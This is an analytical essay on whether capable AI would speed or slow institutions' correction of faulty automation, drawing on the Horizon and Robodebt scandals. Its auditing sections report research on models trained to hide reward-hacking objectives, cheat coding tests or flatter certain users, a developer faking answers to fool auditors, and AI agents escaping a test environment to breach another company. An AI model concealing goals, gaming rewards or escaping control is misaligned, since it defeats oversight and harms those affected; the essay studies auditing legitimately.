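# Would capable AI make institutions better or worse at correcting faulty automation?

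## What correcting a faulty system requires

Faulty automation is a computer system whose outputs are wrong, unlawful or unfair often enough to harm people, whether because of a software bug, a bad rule or a badly trained model. Institutions have used software to make or largely determine decisions about people for decades, and some of that software has always been faulty. How long they keep relying on a faulty system varies widely. In Britain, the Post Office trusted its branch accounting system, Horizon, for most of two decades while it showed losses that had never happened, and courts convicted hundreds of people based on those figures. In Australia, the government ran Robodebt, a scheme for recovering welfare overpayments, for about four years using a calculation that the law did not permit. In both cases, some of the people responsible knew of the fault, or had advice describing it,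 from the start.

Capable AI systems, which can read, write, code and reason at or near the level of a skilled professional on many tasks, could make failures like these last longer or end sooner. Which is more likely depends on what made past failures last as long as they did, and judges and public inquiries have documented these two cases in unusual detail.

### Horizon

The Post Office contracts with subpostmasters to run its local branches. ICL Pathway, now part of the technology company Fujitsu, developed the Horizon system for those branches, and the roll-out ran from about September 1999 to the turn of 2002. Horizon records each transaction at the counter, from stamps to pension payments, and keeps the branch's accounts. At the end of every trading period of four or five weeks, it calculates how much cash and stock the branch should hold, based on the opening amounts and everything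 it has recorded since. The subpostmaster then counts the cash and stock in the branch. If the count is lower than Horizon's figure, the branch has a shortfall.

That sum depends on the accuracy of the record behind it. If a bug drops or duplicates an entry, the expected figure can be too high, and the branch then seems to be missing money it never had. *Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"* (Mr Justice Fraser, 2019), from the High Court case that eventually settled the matter, gives an example. Mr Latif, a subpostmaster whom the Post Office had used to train others, testified that he had followed the ordinary steps to move £2,000 from one terminal to another and that the money had disappeared from the system. The Post Office replied, in essence, that this could not have happened if he had followed the steps, but Fraser believed Mr Latif.

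The Post Office held subpostmasters contractually liable for shortfalls. Some paid out of their own pockets, thousands faced suspension, and many lost their branches. Prosecutors charged others with theft, fraud or false accounting, using Horizon's figures as proof that money was missing. According to the first volume of the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's report (2025), prosecutors often charged both theft and false accounting, and lawyers advised their clients to plead guilty to false accounting because a conviction for theft would probably mean prison. After such a plea, what might have been a software error was on record as a confessed crime, and nobody had any further reason to examine the software.

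The error is better established than what Fujitsu and the Post Office knew about it. Sir Wyn Williams, the retired judge who chairs the inquiry, found that some Fujitsu employees had discovered before the roll-out that Horizon could produce false data. He is also satisfied that a number of Post Office employees, some of them senior, knew or should have known, but he has left the evidence for that finding to a later volume. Documents before the High Court also suggest that Fujitsu employees knew of faults. In February 2006 Anne Chambers, a Fujitsu employee, wrote that one fault "has been around for years and affects a number of sites most weeks". Other Fujitsu records contain debates about whether to tell the Post Office or the subpostmasters at all.

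Subpostmasters complained almost as soon as Horizon was introduced. In 2009 they formed the Justice for Subpostmasters Alliance, and about 555 of them joined a group action that began in 2016. In his judgment of 16 December 2019, Fraser held that the original Horizon, in use until 2010, was "not remotely robust" and that its successor, though somewhat better, did not justify the Post Office's confidence in it. His appendix, *Summary of Bugs, Errors, Defects* (Fraser, 2019), lists 29 numbered faults with effects between 1999 and 2018. Not all of them could alter a branch's accounts, but even the Post Office's expert accepted that there was strong evidence that about a dozen had caused lasting discrepancies. *Note on Potential Appeal of Horizon Judgment* (2019) conceded that the Post Office "has lost on virtually every point". The one exception was that Fraser accepted that the version in use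 since 2017 was relatively robust. Williams has since written that this assumption may no longer be wholly justified.

The judgment did not clear anyone's name. Courts quashed the first convictions in 2020, according to journalist Nick Wallis's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again* (Post Office Scandal, 2026), but they had dealt with fewer than 100 by the spring of 2024, according to Solicitors Journal's *The Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Bill will do little to salvage*. On 10 January 2024 the government committed to quashing convictions en masse through legislation, according to Evennett's *Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Bill* (2024). The UK Parliament's *Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act 2024* (2024) took effect on 24 May. It quashed convictions for theft, fraud, false accounting and related offences in England, Wales and Northern Ireland, where the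 alleged offence fell between September 1996 and the end of 2018 and Horizon was in use. The Scottish Parliament's separate *Post Office (Horizon System) Offences (Scotland) Act 2024* (2024) received Royal Assent three weeks later.

The Westminster Act excludes anyone whose appeal the Court of Appeal had already dismissed or refused to hear, so some of those who challenged their convictions early must appeal again. In England and Wales it covers only prosecutions by the Post Office and the Crown Prosecution Service. The Department for Work and Pensions had also prosecuted subpostmasters, in about 100 cases, and Computer Weekly's *'It beggars belief' as DWP 'drags its heels' over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (July 2026) reported that the department had still not finished reviewing them.

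Volume 1 of the inquiry's report, published on 8 July 2025, covers the harm people suffered and their compensation. Williams estimates that courts across the United Kingdom convicted about 1,000 people on Horizon evidence, though he warns that he cannot be precise. Another 50 to 60 people were accused but not convicted, and often lost their reputations anyway. About 10,000 people were then eligible claimants in the compensation schemes. Families attribute 13 suicides to Horizon. Williams considers this a real possibility but makes no finding on causation, because he lacks the medical evidence and the legal power to do so. At least 59 witnesses told him that they had contemplated suicide, and ten of them had attempted it.

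Volume 2 of the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's report has not appeared, and the inquiry's website still had only Volume 1 in mid-November. Williams (2026), in *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams*, announced in July that he would publish Volumes 2 to 6 together and that he was "still some months away". Rowe, in *Police 'focussing on 15 suspects' in Post Office Horizon scandal probe*, reports that the police have narrowed their investigation to 15 suspects and will set out their future timetable only after the final report.

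### Robodebt

Robodebt was quicker from start to finish, and much simpler. Australia's Department of Human Services proposed it, the Minister for Social Services put it forward as a budget measure in 2015, and a pilot began that year. It aimed to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits going back to the financial year 2010-11. According to the summary of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, it relied heavily on income averaging, which assumes a person earned the same amount every fortnight over a long period. Where the averaged figure differed from what the person had reported, the department raised a debt. The commissioner, Catherine Holmes, quoted by Self-Employed Australia, called the idea that averaging alone could prove a debt "unsound in the first place".

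In 2014, before the scheme began, the Department of Social Services, which advised on the policy, obtained internal legal advice that the proposal was unlawful. The department did not pass this advice on, the broadcaster SBS reported from the commission's hearings, and the scheme went ahead. As Christmas 2016 approached, the department had moved from a limited release to more than 20,000 notices a week, according to *Crude cruel and unlawful robodebt royal commission findings*, an article in the Law Society Journal of New South Wales.

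Public criticism was heavy by the end of that year. *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by Australia's prudential regulator, APRA, records that the government still persisted until November 2019, when it announced that it would stop raising debts based solely on averaging. By then, oversight bodies had held several inquiries. Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed departments' decisions, had struck down averaging in numerous individual cases, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. The scheme continued despite the criticism, inquiries and rulings, and its end coincided with a Federal Court case that Victoria Legal Aid brought for Deanna Amato, which established for the first time that Robodebt was unlawful.

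In November 2020 the government settled a class action, repaying more than A$751 million and adding A$112 million in compensation for some 400,000 people. The ministers' statement in Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* puts the number of victims higher, at more than 500,000, but it comes from a government that had a political interest in its predecessor's failure. Holmes reported in July 2023 that Robodebt was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", as quoted in the law blog post *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023).

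### The five steps of correction

Correction is the whole course from noticing an error to stopping it and repairing the harm. It is easy to think of it as a single event (the institution finds out, and then it acts), but neither history looks like that. Five steps describe them better:

- Detection: someone notices that an output is wrong.
- Attribution: someone traces the error to the system and not to the person it affects.
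- Aggregation: people recognise separate errors as one fault.
- Acknowledgement: the institution accepts, in a way that binds it, that the system is at fault.
- Remedy: the institution stops the faulty output and puts right those it harmed.

Horizon and Robodebt stalled at different points on this course, and for very different lengths of time.

| Step | Horizon | Robodebt |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | No stall. Some Fujitsu staff knew before the roll-out of September 1999, and subpostmasters complained almost at once. | No stall. Lawyers described the problem in 2014, before the first notice. |
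| Attribution | Up to 20 years. Fujitsu staff recorded bugs internally, but the Post Office blamed subpostmasters until December 2019. | Short for people who won at the tribunal; up to four years for those who simply paid. |
| Aggregation | About 10 years, until subpostmasters organised in 2009; another 10 until the court drew up its list of faults. | One to two years, until the public criticism of late 2016. |
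| Acknowledgement | About 10 years from 2009 to the judgment of December 2019. | About three years from late 2016 to November 2019; five from the legal advice. |
| Remedy | Four years and five months from the judgment to the 2024 Act. Compensation still unfinished after nearly seven years. | About one year from the end of averaging to the class-action settlement. |

These spans overlap, so adding them up would count some time twice, and some of the dates are a matter of judgement. Aggregation in Horizon, for example, could be dated from the first complaint or the hundredth. In both cases, whichever dates are chosen, detection took no time, because someone in a position to know had identified the fault before the system reached the public.

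Knowledge of an error's cause also has to reach the person affected. A Fujitsu engineer who writes "bug" on an incident ticket has attributed the error for Fujitsu, but not for the subpostmaster. Fraser found that Fujitsu staff routinely referred to known bugs in such tickets without explicitly telling the subpostmaster concerned about them, and that on too many occasions they closed a ticket with a misleading code after ruling out user error.

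The steps also do not always come in order. A tribunal can cancel one person's averaged debt while the department keeps sending the same notice to everyone else. The Post Office stopped prosecuting on Horizon data in the autumn of 2013, six years before the court forced it to acknowledge the problem. Compensation can also continue long after the dispute is over. By the end of September 2026, the British schemes had paid about £1,731 million to over 14,000 claimants and settled 87% of the claims received, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*. The scheme for people with quashed convictions will accept new submissions until July 2027.

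### Three causes of delay

A correction can stall because nobody can see the error, because nobody can prove it, or because the people who could stop it do not want to. Better technology affects each of these causes differently.

Horizon's faults went uncorrected partly because they were hard to see. Its automated checks missed certain types of bug, some bugs lay undiscovered for years, and the system did not alert subpostmasters to any of them. Each subpostmaster saw only one branch, and small sums made the fault even harder to notice. At the Lepton branch the disputed amount was about £80, and Fraser observed that if the subpostmaster had paid it instead of engaging a forensic accountant, the Post Office would have kept the money and the report that exposed the misleading data would never have emerged. Fujitsu kept no central record of how many bugs it had discovered through subpostmasters'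 reports, and figures for the accounting corrections that the Post Office issued because of such faults were missing for most of the system's life. In Robodebt, by contrast, very little was hidden. The method was a rule that anyone could state in a sentence, and lawyers found the flaw by considering the proposal.

Even a person who is sure that the computer is wrong may be unable to prove it. The only record of the keys pressed in a branch was in an audit store that the Post Office itself could consult only through Fujitsu, and a court in England or Wales would presume that the computer had worked properly unless someone produced evidence that it had not. Welfare recipients in Australia had a smaller version of the same problem, because a notice in 2016 could concern wages from 2010 or 2011, and few people keep payslips that long. Still, recipients who reached the tribunal often won, which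 suggests that people with the stamina or legal help could prove their case.

That leaves unwillingness, for which the evidence is strongest. In August 2015 the Post Office told its subpostmasters there was "no evidence" that computer faults had caused money to go missing at the branches featured in a BBC programme. In July 2016 its board approved a strategy paper that described the Post Office's IT as not fit for purpose. On 28 July its solicitors wrote to the claimants that investigations had consistently pointed to human error or dishonesty in the branches. That month someone senior halted, within hours, an inquiry the chief executive had requested into one critic's allegations. Fraser wrote of "institutional obstinacy" and compared the Post Office's position to maintaining that the earth is flat. He also recorded a motive, which was that the Post Office regarded the litigation as an existential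 threat to its business.

Holmes came to a similar view of the Australian departments. In her preface (in Tasmanian Times' *Report*, 2023), she described how far public servants went to oblige ministers who wanted savings, and found "dishonesty and collusion" to conceal the scheme's lack of legal foundation.

Unwillingness and lack of information both keep institutions from correcting faulty systems, and the two interact. The Post Office could refuse to admit its system's faults as long as nobody outside could contradict it. That changed when the claimants' expert, Jason Coyne, was able to match Fujitsu's incident tickets and error logs to the kinds of loss that subpostmasters described. By the end of a hard-fought trial, the Post Office had to accept that a great many bugs existed. In Robodebt, there was proof in case after case at the tribunal, but the department carried on because a ruling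 about one person's debt did not oblige it to change the method. Evidence seems to work on an unwilling institution when the institution cannot treat it as applying to only one case.

### What would count as an improvement

Capable AI makes an institution better at correcting faulty automation if the institution remedies errors sooner, and with less harm along the way, than it would have without capable AI. The time to remedy is counted from the first wrong output, even if nobody has complained yet, and continues past any minister's announcement of a review until the harm done to people has been put right.

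Correction time and harm should be assessed separately because one can fall while the other rises. If a faulty system wrongs *r* people a week and correction takes *T* weeks, it wrongs *r* × *T* people. If AI halves the correction time but also lets the institution process three times as many cases at the same error rate, the system wrongs 50% more people than before. The severity of harm also differed between the two scandals. British courts convicted an average of fewer than two people a week on Horizon evidence, with ruinous results for each of them. At its late-2016 pace, Robodebt sent out more than 80,000 notices a month, most of them far less grave than a criminal conviction. Counting victims alone would therefore be misleading, so an assessment of harm must also include severity.

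No institution can be observed both with and without capable AI at the same time, so the evidence has to come from parts of the process and from how other institutions fared with other systems. The two cases also call for some caution, because they are famous for having gone so badly. Faults that an alert department repairs within a fortnight don't lead to a royal commission, and those that nobody discovers go unrecorded.

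Horizon and Robodebt are still a sobering baseline, because the Post Office resisted correction for twenty years and the Australian government for about four without capable AI. Horizon was conventional software, and its engineers could read the code and logged its bugs by name. Robodebt used a formula that a clerk could work out on paper. Neither relied on a model whose reasoning was hidden from its makers. The Post Office's solicitors also wrote their letters blaming subpostmasters without AI.

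## Whether opaque models make errors harder to establish

A system is opaque when an affected person, official or court cannot see why it gave an output. The problem is older than machine learning. Horizon's engineers could read its code, but the system was opaque to almost everyone it harmed. *How the Machine 'Thinks'*, a 2016 paper by the sociologist Jenna Burrell, distinguishes three reasons for opacity. A company or government may keep a system secret on purpose. The people who need to understand it may lack the technical skill. Or the system may be a learned model, trained on examples instead of written as rules, that even an expert with full access finds hard to follow.

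Secrecy was the main obstacle to establishing errors in Horizon, because Fujitsu held both the bug records and the keystroke data. Subpostmasters also lacked the skill to do much with the source code, even if they had obtained it. The claimants overcame both obstacles in the litigation once they had the incident tickets and an expert who could read them.

Robodebt's income averaging was barely opaque, and recipients lacked the legal skill to challenge it. The scheme still lasted for years, so an institution can resist correction even when its automation is not very opaque.

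Neither system was a learned model. This matters for the future because even an expert with a complete learned model may be unable to say why it refused someone. Disclosure can overcome secrecy, and an expert can make up for a lack of skill, but both together may not be enough to explain a learned model's decision.

### What a learned model adds

To build a learned model, developers choose something to predict, collect past cases, and run a training procedure that adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until its predictions fit those cases. A small model may have hundreds of weights, and a large language model has billions. Both the training method and the number of weights affect anyone who wants to show that an output was wrong.

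An opaque model has no written rule that lawyers can compare with the law. In 2014, Australian government lawyers could compare the proposed averaging method with the social security legislation and see that the two did not match. Lawyers who receive a table of weights can only compare the model's outputs with the law, one case at a time.

Fujitsu's engineers could describe a fault in Horizon, look for the Post Office branches it had affected and write a correction. A learned model's error usually has no single line of code to correct, because it comes from many weights acting together, shaped by the choice of training data or of what the model predicts. Its developers can retrain it and find that the error has become rarer without ever learning what caused it.

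A language model may also refuse a file on one run and approve the same file on the next, because it normally picks each word partly by chance. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) lists what an investigator may need to reproduce an answer, including the model version, the settings, the random seed and any documents the system had retrieved at the time. Some of this is lost once the request ends unless someone has arranged to log it.

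Finally, the model may change before anyone hears the complaint. A provider can update or retire a model without telling its customers, and the investigator then examines a system that did not make the decision. Dehghantanha and Homayoun illustrate this with an invented case in which a financial firm's AI assistant steers clients towards a fraudulent product. The provider, which holds the weights and training data, traces the behaviour to poisoned training examples with high confidence. The firm has only logs and reaches its conclusion with medium confidence. The regulator has transcripts and a version number for a model that no longer exists, and cannot tell whether the fault lay in the model or in its inputs. Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose a verifiable, timestamped record that ties each output to the exact model version and settings that produced it.

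The last two problems are less specific to learned models than they seem. Fujitsu changed Horizon throughout its life, and some of its bugs appeared only intermittently. A simple scoring model, such as one a welfare department might use to rank claims, always gives the same score for the same data. An institution that stores the version, settings and inputs can rerun an old decision. The European Union's AI Act will require high-risk systems to record events automatically for a similar purpose, but even good records do not supply a rule where none exists.

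### One refused claim, decided twice

Suppose the law grants a benefit to anyone whose income over the past four weeks was below £800. A seasonal worker earns £13,000 between April and September, earns nothing afterwards and claims in December. The department's program averages her annual income over 13 four-week periods, gets £1,000 and refuses the claim.

Suppose the department replaces this program with a model trained on past claims to estimate how likely a claim is to be ineligible, and refuses any claim that scores above 0.70. Her claim scores 0.74. The training data include claims from thousands of seasonal workers whom the old program wrongly refused, all labeled ineligible. The model has therefore learned the old mistake, but the mistake no longer appears in a written rule.

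| What she needs to show | Written rule | Learned model |
|---|---|---|
| Her recent income was nil | Yes, from bank statements | Yes, from bank statements |
| The refusal was unlawful | Yes. The rule uses annual income and the law uses four weeks. | Yes, while the law sets an income test. Much harder if it asks for a judgement, such as whether she is genuinely looking for work. |
| What caused the error | Yes. £13,000 ÷ 13 gives the department's own figure. | No. She cannot derive 0.74 from anything she holds. |
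| Other people are affected | Yes. The division goes wrong for many people with uneven earnings. | Not from her own case. She needs many other claims, or permission to query the model. |
| The system would do it again | Yes. Anyone can repeat the sum. | Only if the department kept the version that scored her. |

The claimant can win her appeal whether the department uses a written rule or a learned model, because the law sets a fixed test and she can prove that she meets it. But her win helps other people more under the written rule, because her evidence shows that the rule is wrong as well as the decision. With a model, the department can pay her, call her case an unlucky exception in a system that is usually right, and keep using the model. Robodebt's administrators kept using their method even though it was plain to see, and a learned model would have made that easier to excuse.

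The comparison assumes that she can see the written rule. If the department keeps it secret, she has to guess it from the result, which is possible for a simple division but not for software as large as Horizon.

### Why a model may be easier to test than an official

*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, by Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Cass Sunstein, makes a serious argument for the opposite view, that algorithms can make discrimination easier to establish. Kleinberg and his colleagues restated the argument more briefly two years later. Much of their reasoning also applies to other systematic errors.

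People are bad witnesses to their own decisions. An official who has refused a claim may lie about the reason or not know it. Nobody can give her the same claim again with one fact changed and expect a fresh answer, because she will remember the first version and guess why she is being asked. A court that wants to know whether an irrelevant fact influenced her has to infer it from stray remarks and patterns in her other decisions.

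An examiner can test directly whether a particular fact affected a model's score. For example, the examiner can resubmit a seasonal worker's claim with the date of her last wage moved from September to November and nothing else changed. If the score drops from 0.74 to 0.31, the gap in her employment had raised it. The examiner can then repeat the test on thousands of other claims, without needing to understand the model's weights.

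Building a model also forces people to make choices that officials can leave vague. *Algorithms as discrimination detectors* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2020) argues that algorithms demand far more specificity than human decision-making usually allows. Someone has to decide exactly what the model will predict, which data it will learn from and which facts it may use. An examiner with records of those choices can question each one separately. In the seasonal worker's case, the faulty choice was to treat old refusals as proof of ineligibility, and an examiner who asked about the training labels would have found it quickly.

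The argument is right about what testing can do, but the contrast it draws with people is slightly too strong. *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2026) proposes a statistical test for unjustified disparities, in which members of one group fare better than similarly qualified members of another. The test works on both human and algorithmic decisions, so an auditor with enough records can use it on a department staffed entirely by people. But the auditor cannot take one official's decision on one file and rerun it with a single fact changed.

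Testing a model by changing one fact at a time can miss cases where it reacts to a combination of facts, such as a gap in employment together with a recent change of address. The examiner also needs some idea of which facts to change.

Kleinberg and colleagues themselves make the most important qualification, which is that algorithms could make discrimination easier to detect with the right changes to legal and regulatory systems. Someone has to keep the records and give examiners access to the model. Any software can in principle be tested, and the Post Office could have let an outsider run test transactions through Horizon in 1999. But this doesn't help claimants who aren't allowed to run the tests.

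### What researchers found in a health-risk algorithm

A 2019 study shows how much outsiders can establish when they do have data. American health systems used a commercial algorithm to pick out patients with complex needs for extra help, and it reached some 100 million people, according to PBS's *Widely used algorithm for follow up care in hospitals is racially biased*. The study, *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues, compared the algorithm's risk scores with how ill patients were.

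Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same algorithm score, with more signs of uncontrolled illness. They traced the disparity to the algorithm's prediction of health care costs, which its users treated as a measure of need. Because of unequal access to care, less money was spent on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. Correcting the disparity would have raised the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

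The vendor reran the analysis on its own national data, confirmed the bias and worked with the researchers on a fix. According to PBS, a retrained version that used patients' biological data instead of insurance claims reduced the bias by 84%. The original had failed to account for nearly 50,000 chronic conditions among Black patients. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cautions that the findings came from one algorithm at one academic medical centre, though the vendor's own check makes it unlikely that the bias was limited to that centre.

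The researchers established the error without having to explain how the model weighed one fact against another. They needed scores for many patients, medical records showing who was ill, and knowledge of what the developers had built the model to predict. With only the scores and records, they could have documented the disparity but only guessed at its cause. Patients had none of this information, and those the algorithm passed over received no refusal letter and had no reason to suspect that a computer was involved, so complaints would probably never have exposed the fault.

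The vendor's response was also unlike anything in the Horizon case. The vendor faced a finding about its whole method, the problem had a known cause and a workable repair, and no court had convicted anyone based on its scores. Because the vendor had little to lose by cooperating, it would be rash to credit the statistics alone for the correction.

### What auditors can find without seeing inside

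The hospital algorithm's fault came from a choice that its developers could state in a sentence. A model's fault is harder to establish when nobody chose it or wrote it down. Researchers study this problem by deliberately planting a fault in a model and asking others to find it.

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic trained a language model to exploit flaws in how its training rewarded it, then trained it to conceal this objective. Four teams who did not know the objective investigated the model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them found it. The fourth had only API access, so it could only send the model inputs and read the outputs. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) contrasts this team with one that had the model's weights and training data and succeeded.

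Someone outside a government department could usually do at most what the failed team could, which was query the model. But one team's failure is weak evidence, and the comparison does not show how much the weights helped the other teams and how much the training data did. This matters because analyzing weights takes rare expertise, while almost anyone can search training documents.

Sheshadri and colleagues ran a much larger test. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as deferring to users who are wrong or favouring one country's interests, and trained the models not to confess. An AI investigator then questioned each model and made ten guesses at what was wrong with it. With ordinary chat alone, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of attempts. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without looking inside the model. It used a second AI system to write many varied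 openings, had the model continue them as raw text outside the usual chat format, and gave the investigator the results.

Tools that read the model's internal activity, the numbers it computes while producing an answer, did less well. On the easiest group of models, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained more strongly not to confess, they made the investigator slightly worse. An auditor also still has to interpret what these tools show. In one case, a tool correctly showed activity related to the input and output formats of programming contests, but the investigator never worked out that the model was cheating on coding tests.

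One of the planted behaviours shows why an ordinary complainant might never find such a fault. The model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and behaved normally with everyone else, so nobody else could have discovered the fault by using it. None of the internal tools helped. The investigator found it by making the model write the user's side of the conversation, which worked in 29 of 32 attempts across two versions of the model. The model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, which gave the investigator a hypothesis to test. A welfare model that mistreats one small group would look just as normal to most of its users.

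Other work gives more reason to examine a model's internals. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) describes a method that compares a model's internal activity with patterns already catalogued from other models and examines what those patterns don't account for. The researchers planted three hidden objectives, including promoting a fictional brand of mousse, in each of two models. In all six paired runs, the method ranked the internal feature that matched the planted objective first. But to produce that ranking, the researchers compared prompts that triggered the objective with prompts that did not, and an auditor who has such prompts already knows roughly where the problem is.

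The investigators in these experiments knew there was something to find, which made their task easier than a real audit in that respect. But the experiments may also understate what auditors could achieve. The *AuditBench* investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model well behind the best now available, so its success rates are a poor guide to how well a stronger investigator would do.

### What kind of access the auditor needs

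The disagreement over internals makes more sense once the auditor's task is specified. Goyal and colleagues separately varied how much of a model's internals the auditor could see, how many queries the auditor could make, and how much computing power went into analysing the answers. They tried this on several tasks and found that the most valuable resource depended on the task.

In tests of whether a model treats two groups differently, the number of queries mattered more than access to the model's internals. The researchers trained 1,650 small models and had an automated auditor use 4 to 100 queries to estimate the gap between each model's average predictions for the two groups. With a reasonably powerful auditor, more queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 on a scale where the largest possible gap is 1, while more access to internals cut it by 0.01 to 0.03.

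With enough of a model's answers, an auditor can detect a difference in how often it refuses claims from two groups without seeing inside the model. If the model refuses about 30% of claims and the auditor tests *n* claims from each group, the standard error of the difference between the two refusal rates is roughly √(2 × 0.3 × 0.7 / *n*). With 50 claims per group, that is about 9 percentage points, too large to reliably detect a real difference of 5 points. With 5,000 per group, it is under 1 point.

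The result reverses when the institution might cheat. In another task, a dishonest developer sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different, carefully chosen input. An auditor who saw only final answers detected this no better than chance, however many queries it made. Detection improved only with access to the model's raw score and then to its internal activity, which is harder to fake consistently.

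This finding limits what an auditor can establish with thousands of queries. The queries are useful only if the answers come from the system that decides real claims, and an institution as determined as the Post Office might not be trusted on that point. Including old claims among the test queries is a partial safeguard. Claimants already hold the letters that the live system produced, so an auditor can check whether the test version gives the same results. This works only if the institution has kept the version that decided those claims.

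Access to a model's internals does not always reveal dishonesty either. Goyal and colleagues also trained detectors to tell when a language model was lying. With full access and plenty of data, the detectors scored 0.99 on the type of lie they had trained on, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On new types of lie, the average score fell to 0.67. An auditor who can recognise a known fault from a model's internals may therefore miss a new kind of fault.

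The institution or its supplier usually decides what an auditor sees. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that developers still decide whether outsiders can access the most advanced models, and that this access is often limited to sending queries. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) says that competition has made companies more secretive about their data and designs. It adds that internal teams have the deepest technical access, while outsiders often observe behaviour that controlled testing misses.

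Outside investigators of an AI failure can face tight limits. In July 2026 AI agents belonging to OpenAI escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Goyal and colleagues describe the only external investigation, in which three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance. The researchers could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. A person appealing against a refused benefit could expect much less access than these researchers had, because this incident was public and its victim was a company.

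### When opacity protects an institution

A learned model protects an institution most when nobody outside it can determine the right answer. If the law asks whether income was below £800, a bank statement exposes an error whatever produced it. If the model estimates whether a claimant is credible or likely to commit fraud, the claimant has no such document. People whom the institution refuses or investigates may also never get the chance to prove the prediction wrong. Statistical tests can still show that one group fares worse, but not that a particular claimant's score was wrong.

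Learned models could also weaken the method that finally worked against the Post Office, where claimants relied on faults that Fujitsu's engineers had already understood and written down. An institution that runs a learned model may have no such documents, because nobody there ever worked out what was wrong. Its officials could then truthfully deny knowing of any fault. A court that ordered disclosure would get weights, training data and test results, and would need someone to run new experiments on them.

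For errors that show up across many cases, outsiders' access matters more than whether anyone can interpret the model. An outsider who can query the version that made the decisions, and compare its outputs with what later happened to people, is better placed to find these errors than any subpostmaster was. They could connect separate errors in weeks, while Horizon's victims needed ten years just to organise. Without that access, a learned model is harder to challenge than Horizon was, because nobody has described the fault and outsiders still can't see the records.

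## Vendor secrecy and the burden of proof

Someone accused because of a faulty system's output needs evidence of the fault, and the supplier usually holds that evidence. Secrecy and the burden of proof would each do less harm alone, since prosecutors who had to prove that the software worked would need to get the supplier's records themselves, and the accused could search the records if they were open. Subpostmasters faced both obstacles. Courts expected them to show that Horizon might have failed, while Fujitsu held the list of Horizon's failures.

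### The known error log

Fujitsu's support staff recorded recurring problems in a database called the Known Error Log. Each entry described a problem's symptoms and what to do about it, so that engineers could recognise it on later calls. The log would have been excellent evidence for a subpostmaster with an unexplained shortfall, since an entry might match what had happened in the branch. But subpostmasters had no access to the log, and probably few of them knew it existed.

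Lee Castleton, who ran a branch in Bridlington, fought the Post Office in the High Court without a lawyer over a shortfall of about £26,000. In 2007 the judge held that, because Castleton had signed the branch accounts, he had to prove them wrong. He could not, and the court ordered him to pay costs of about £321,000, which bankrupted him.

Seema Misra had lawyers and a computer expert when she stood trial for theft in 2010. Her lawyers sought more of Horizon's records and asked the court to halt the case for lack of them, but the court refused. Days before the trial, a Post Office lawyer received a document about a bug that had affected some 60 branches, but the defence never saw it. The jury convicted her. Lord Arbuthnot, a Conservative peer who has long campaigned for the subpostmasters, told the House of Lords that she was eight weeks pregnant when the judge sent her to prison, on her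 son's tenth birthday. His speech is republished in Parallel Parliament's *All 1 Lord Arbuthnot of Edrom contributions to the Victims and Courts* (2026).

The Post Office's contract with Fujitsu included a limited number of requests each year for detailed branch transaction data, and the Post Office had to pay extra for any more. This gave it a financial reason not to check disputed shortfalls, and because Horizon was presumed to be right, it seldom had to.

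The log finally came out in the group action *Bates v Post Office*, named after Alan Bates, who founded the subpostmasters' alliance. By Mr Justice Fraser's account, the Post Office first cast doubt on whether the log existed, then argued that it was irrelevant, and then said that it belonged to Fujitsu and was not the Post Office's to disclose. At a hearing in 2017, the Post Office's barrister called the log a red herring. The claimants obtained it anyway, and it became part of their expert's evidence. In autumn 2019, after the trial had ended, the Post Office told the court that, contrary to what it had said before, Fujitsu had kept earlier versions of the entries.

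Disclosure shifted the argument from whether Horizon could go wrong to how often it had, but obtaining it was expensive. The Post Office settled for £57.75 million in December 2019, and legal and funding costs took about £46 million of that. The claimants found backers for a case on that scale only because there were 555 of them, and few other people wrongly accused by a public body could do the same.

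In April 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in *Hamilton v Post Office*. It found that the Post Office had in effect reversed the burden of proof by treating a shortfall shown by an unreliable system as a definite loss and leaving the accused to prove that no money was missing.

### How the presumption arose

Until 2000, a prosecutor in England and Wales who relied on a computer's output had to show that the computer had been working. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 made a computer-produced document inadmissible unless it was shown that there were no reasonable grounds for thinking it inaccurate because of improper use, and that the computer had been operating properly or any malfunction could not have affected the document. The UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), a call for evidence on whether to change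 the present rule, quotes the section.

The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended in 1997 that Parliament repeal section 69 without replacing it. It considered the requirement impractical and believed that most computer errors were either obvious or caused by bad data. Horizon's bugs were neither, and the false shortfalls they created looked just like theft or carelessness. Parliament repealed the section in 1999. Arbuthnot says it did so partly because the Post Office had asked for the change to make prosecutions easier.

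Courts then fell back on the presumption of reliability, under which a computer is assumed to have worked properly unless there is evidence that it did not. If the defence can show that the software may have malfunctioned, the prosecution must prove that it worked. But even a reason to suspect a malfunction is hard to find without bug reports, and a defendant who can only deny taking the money has not supplied one.

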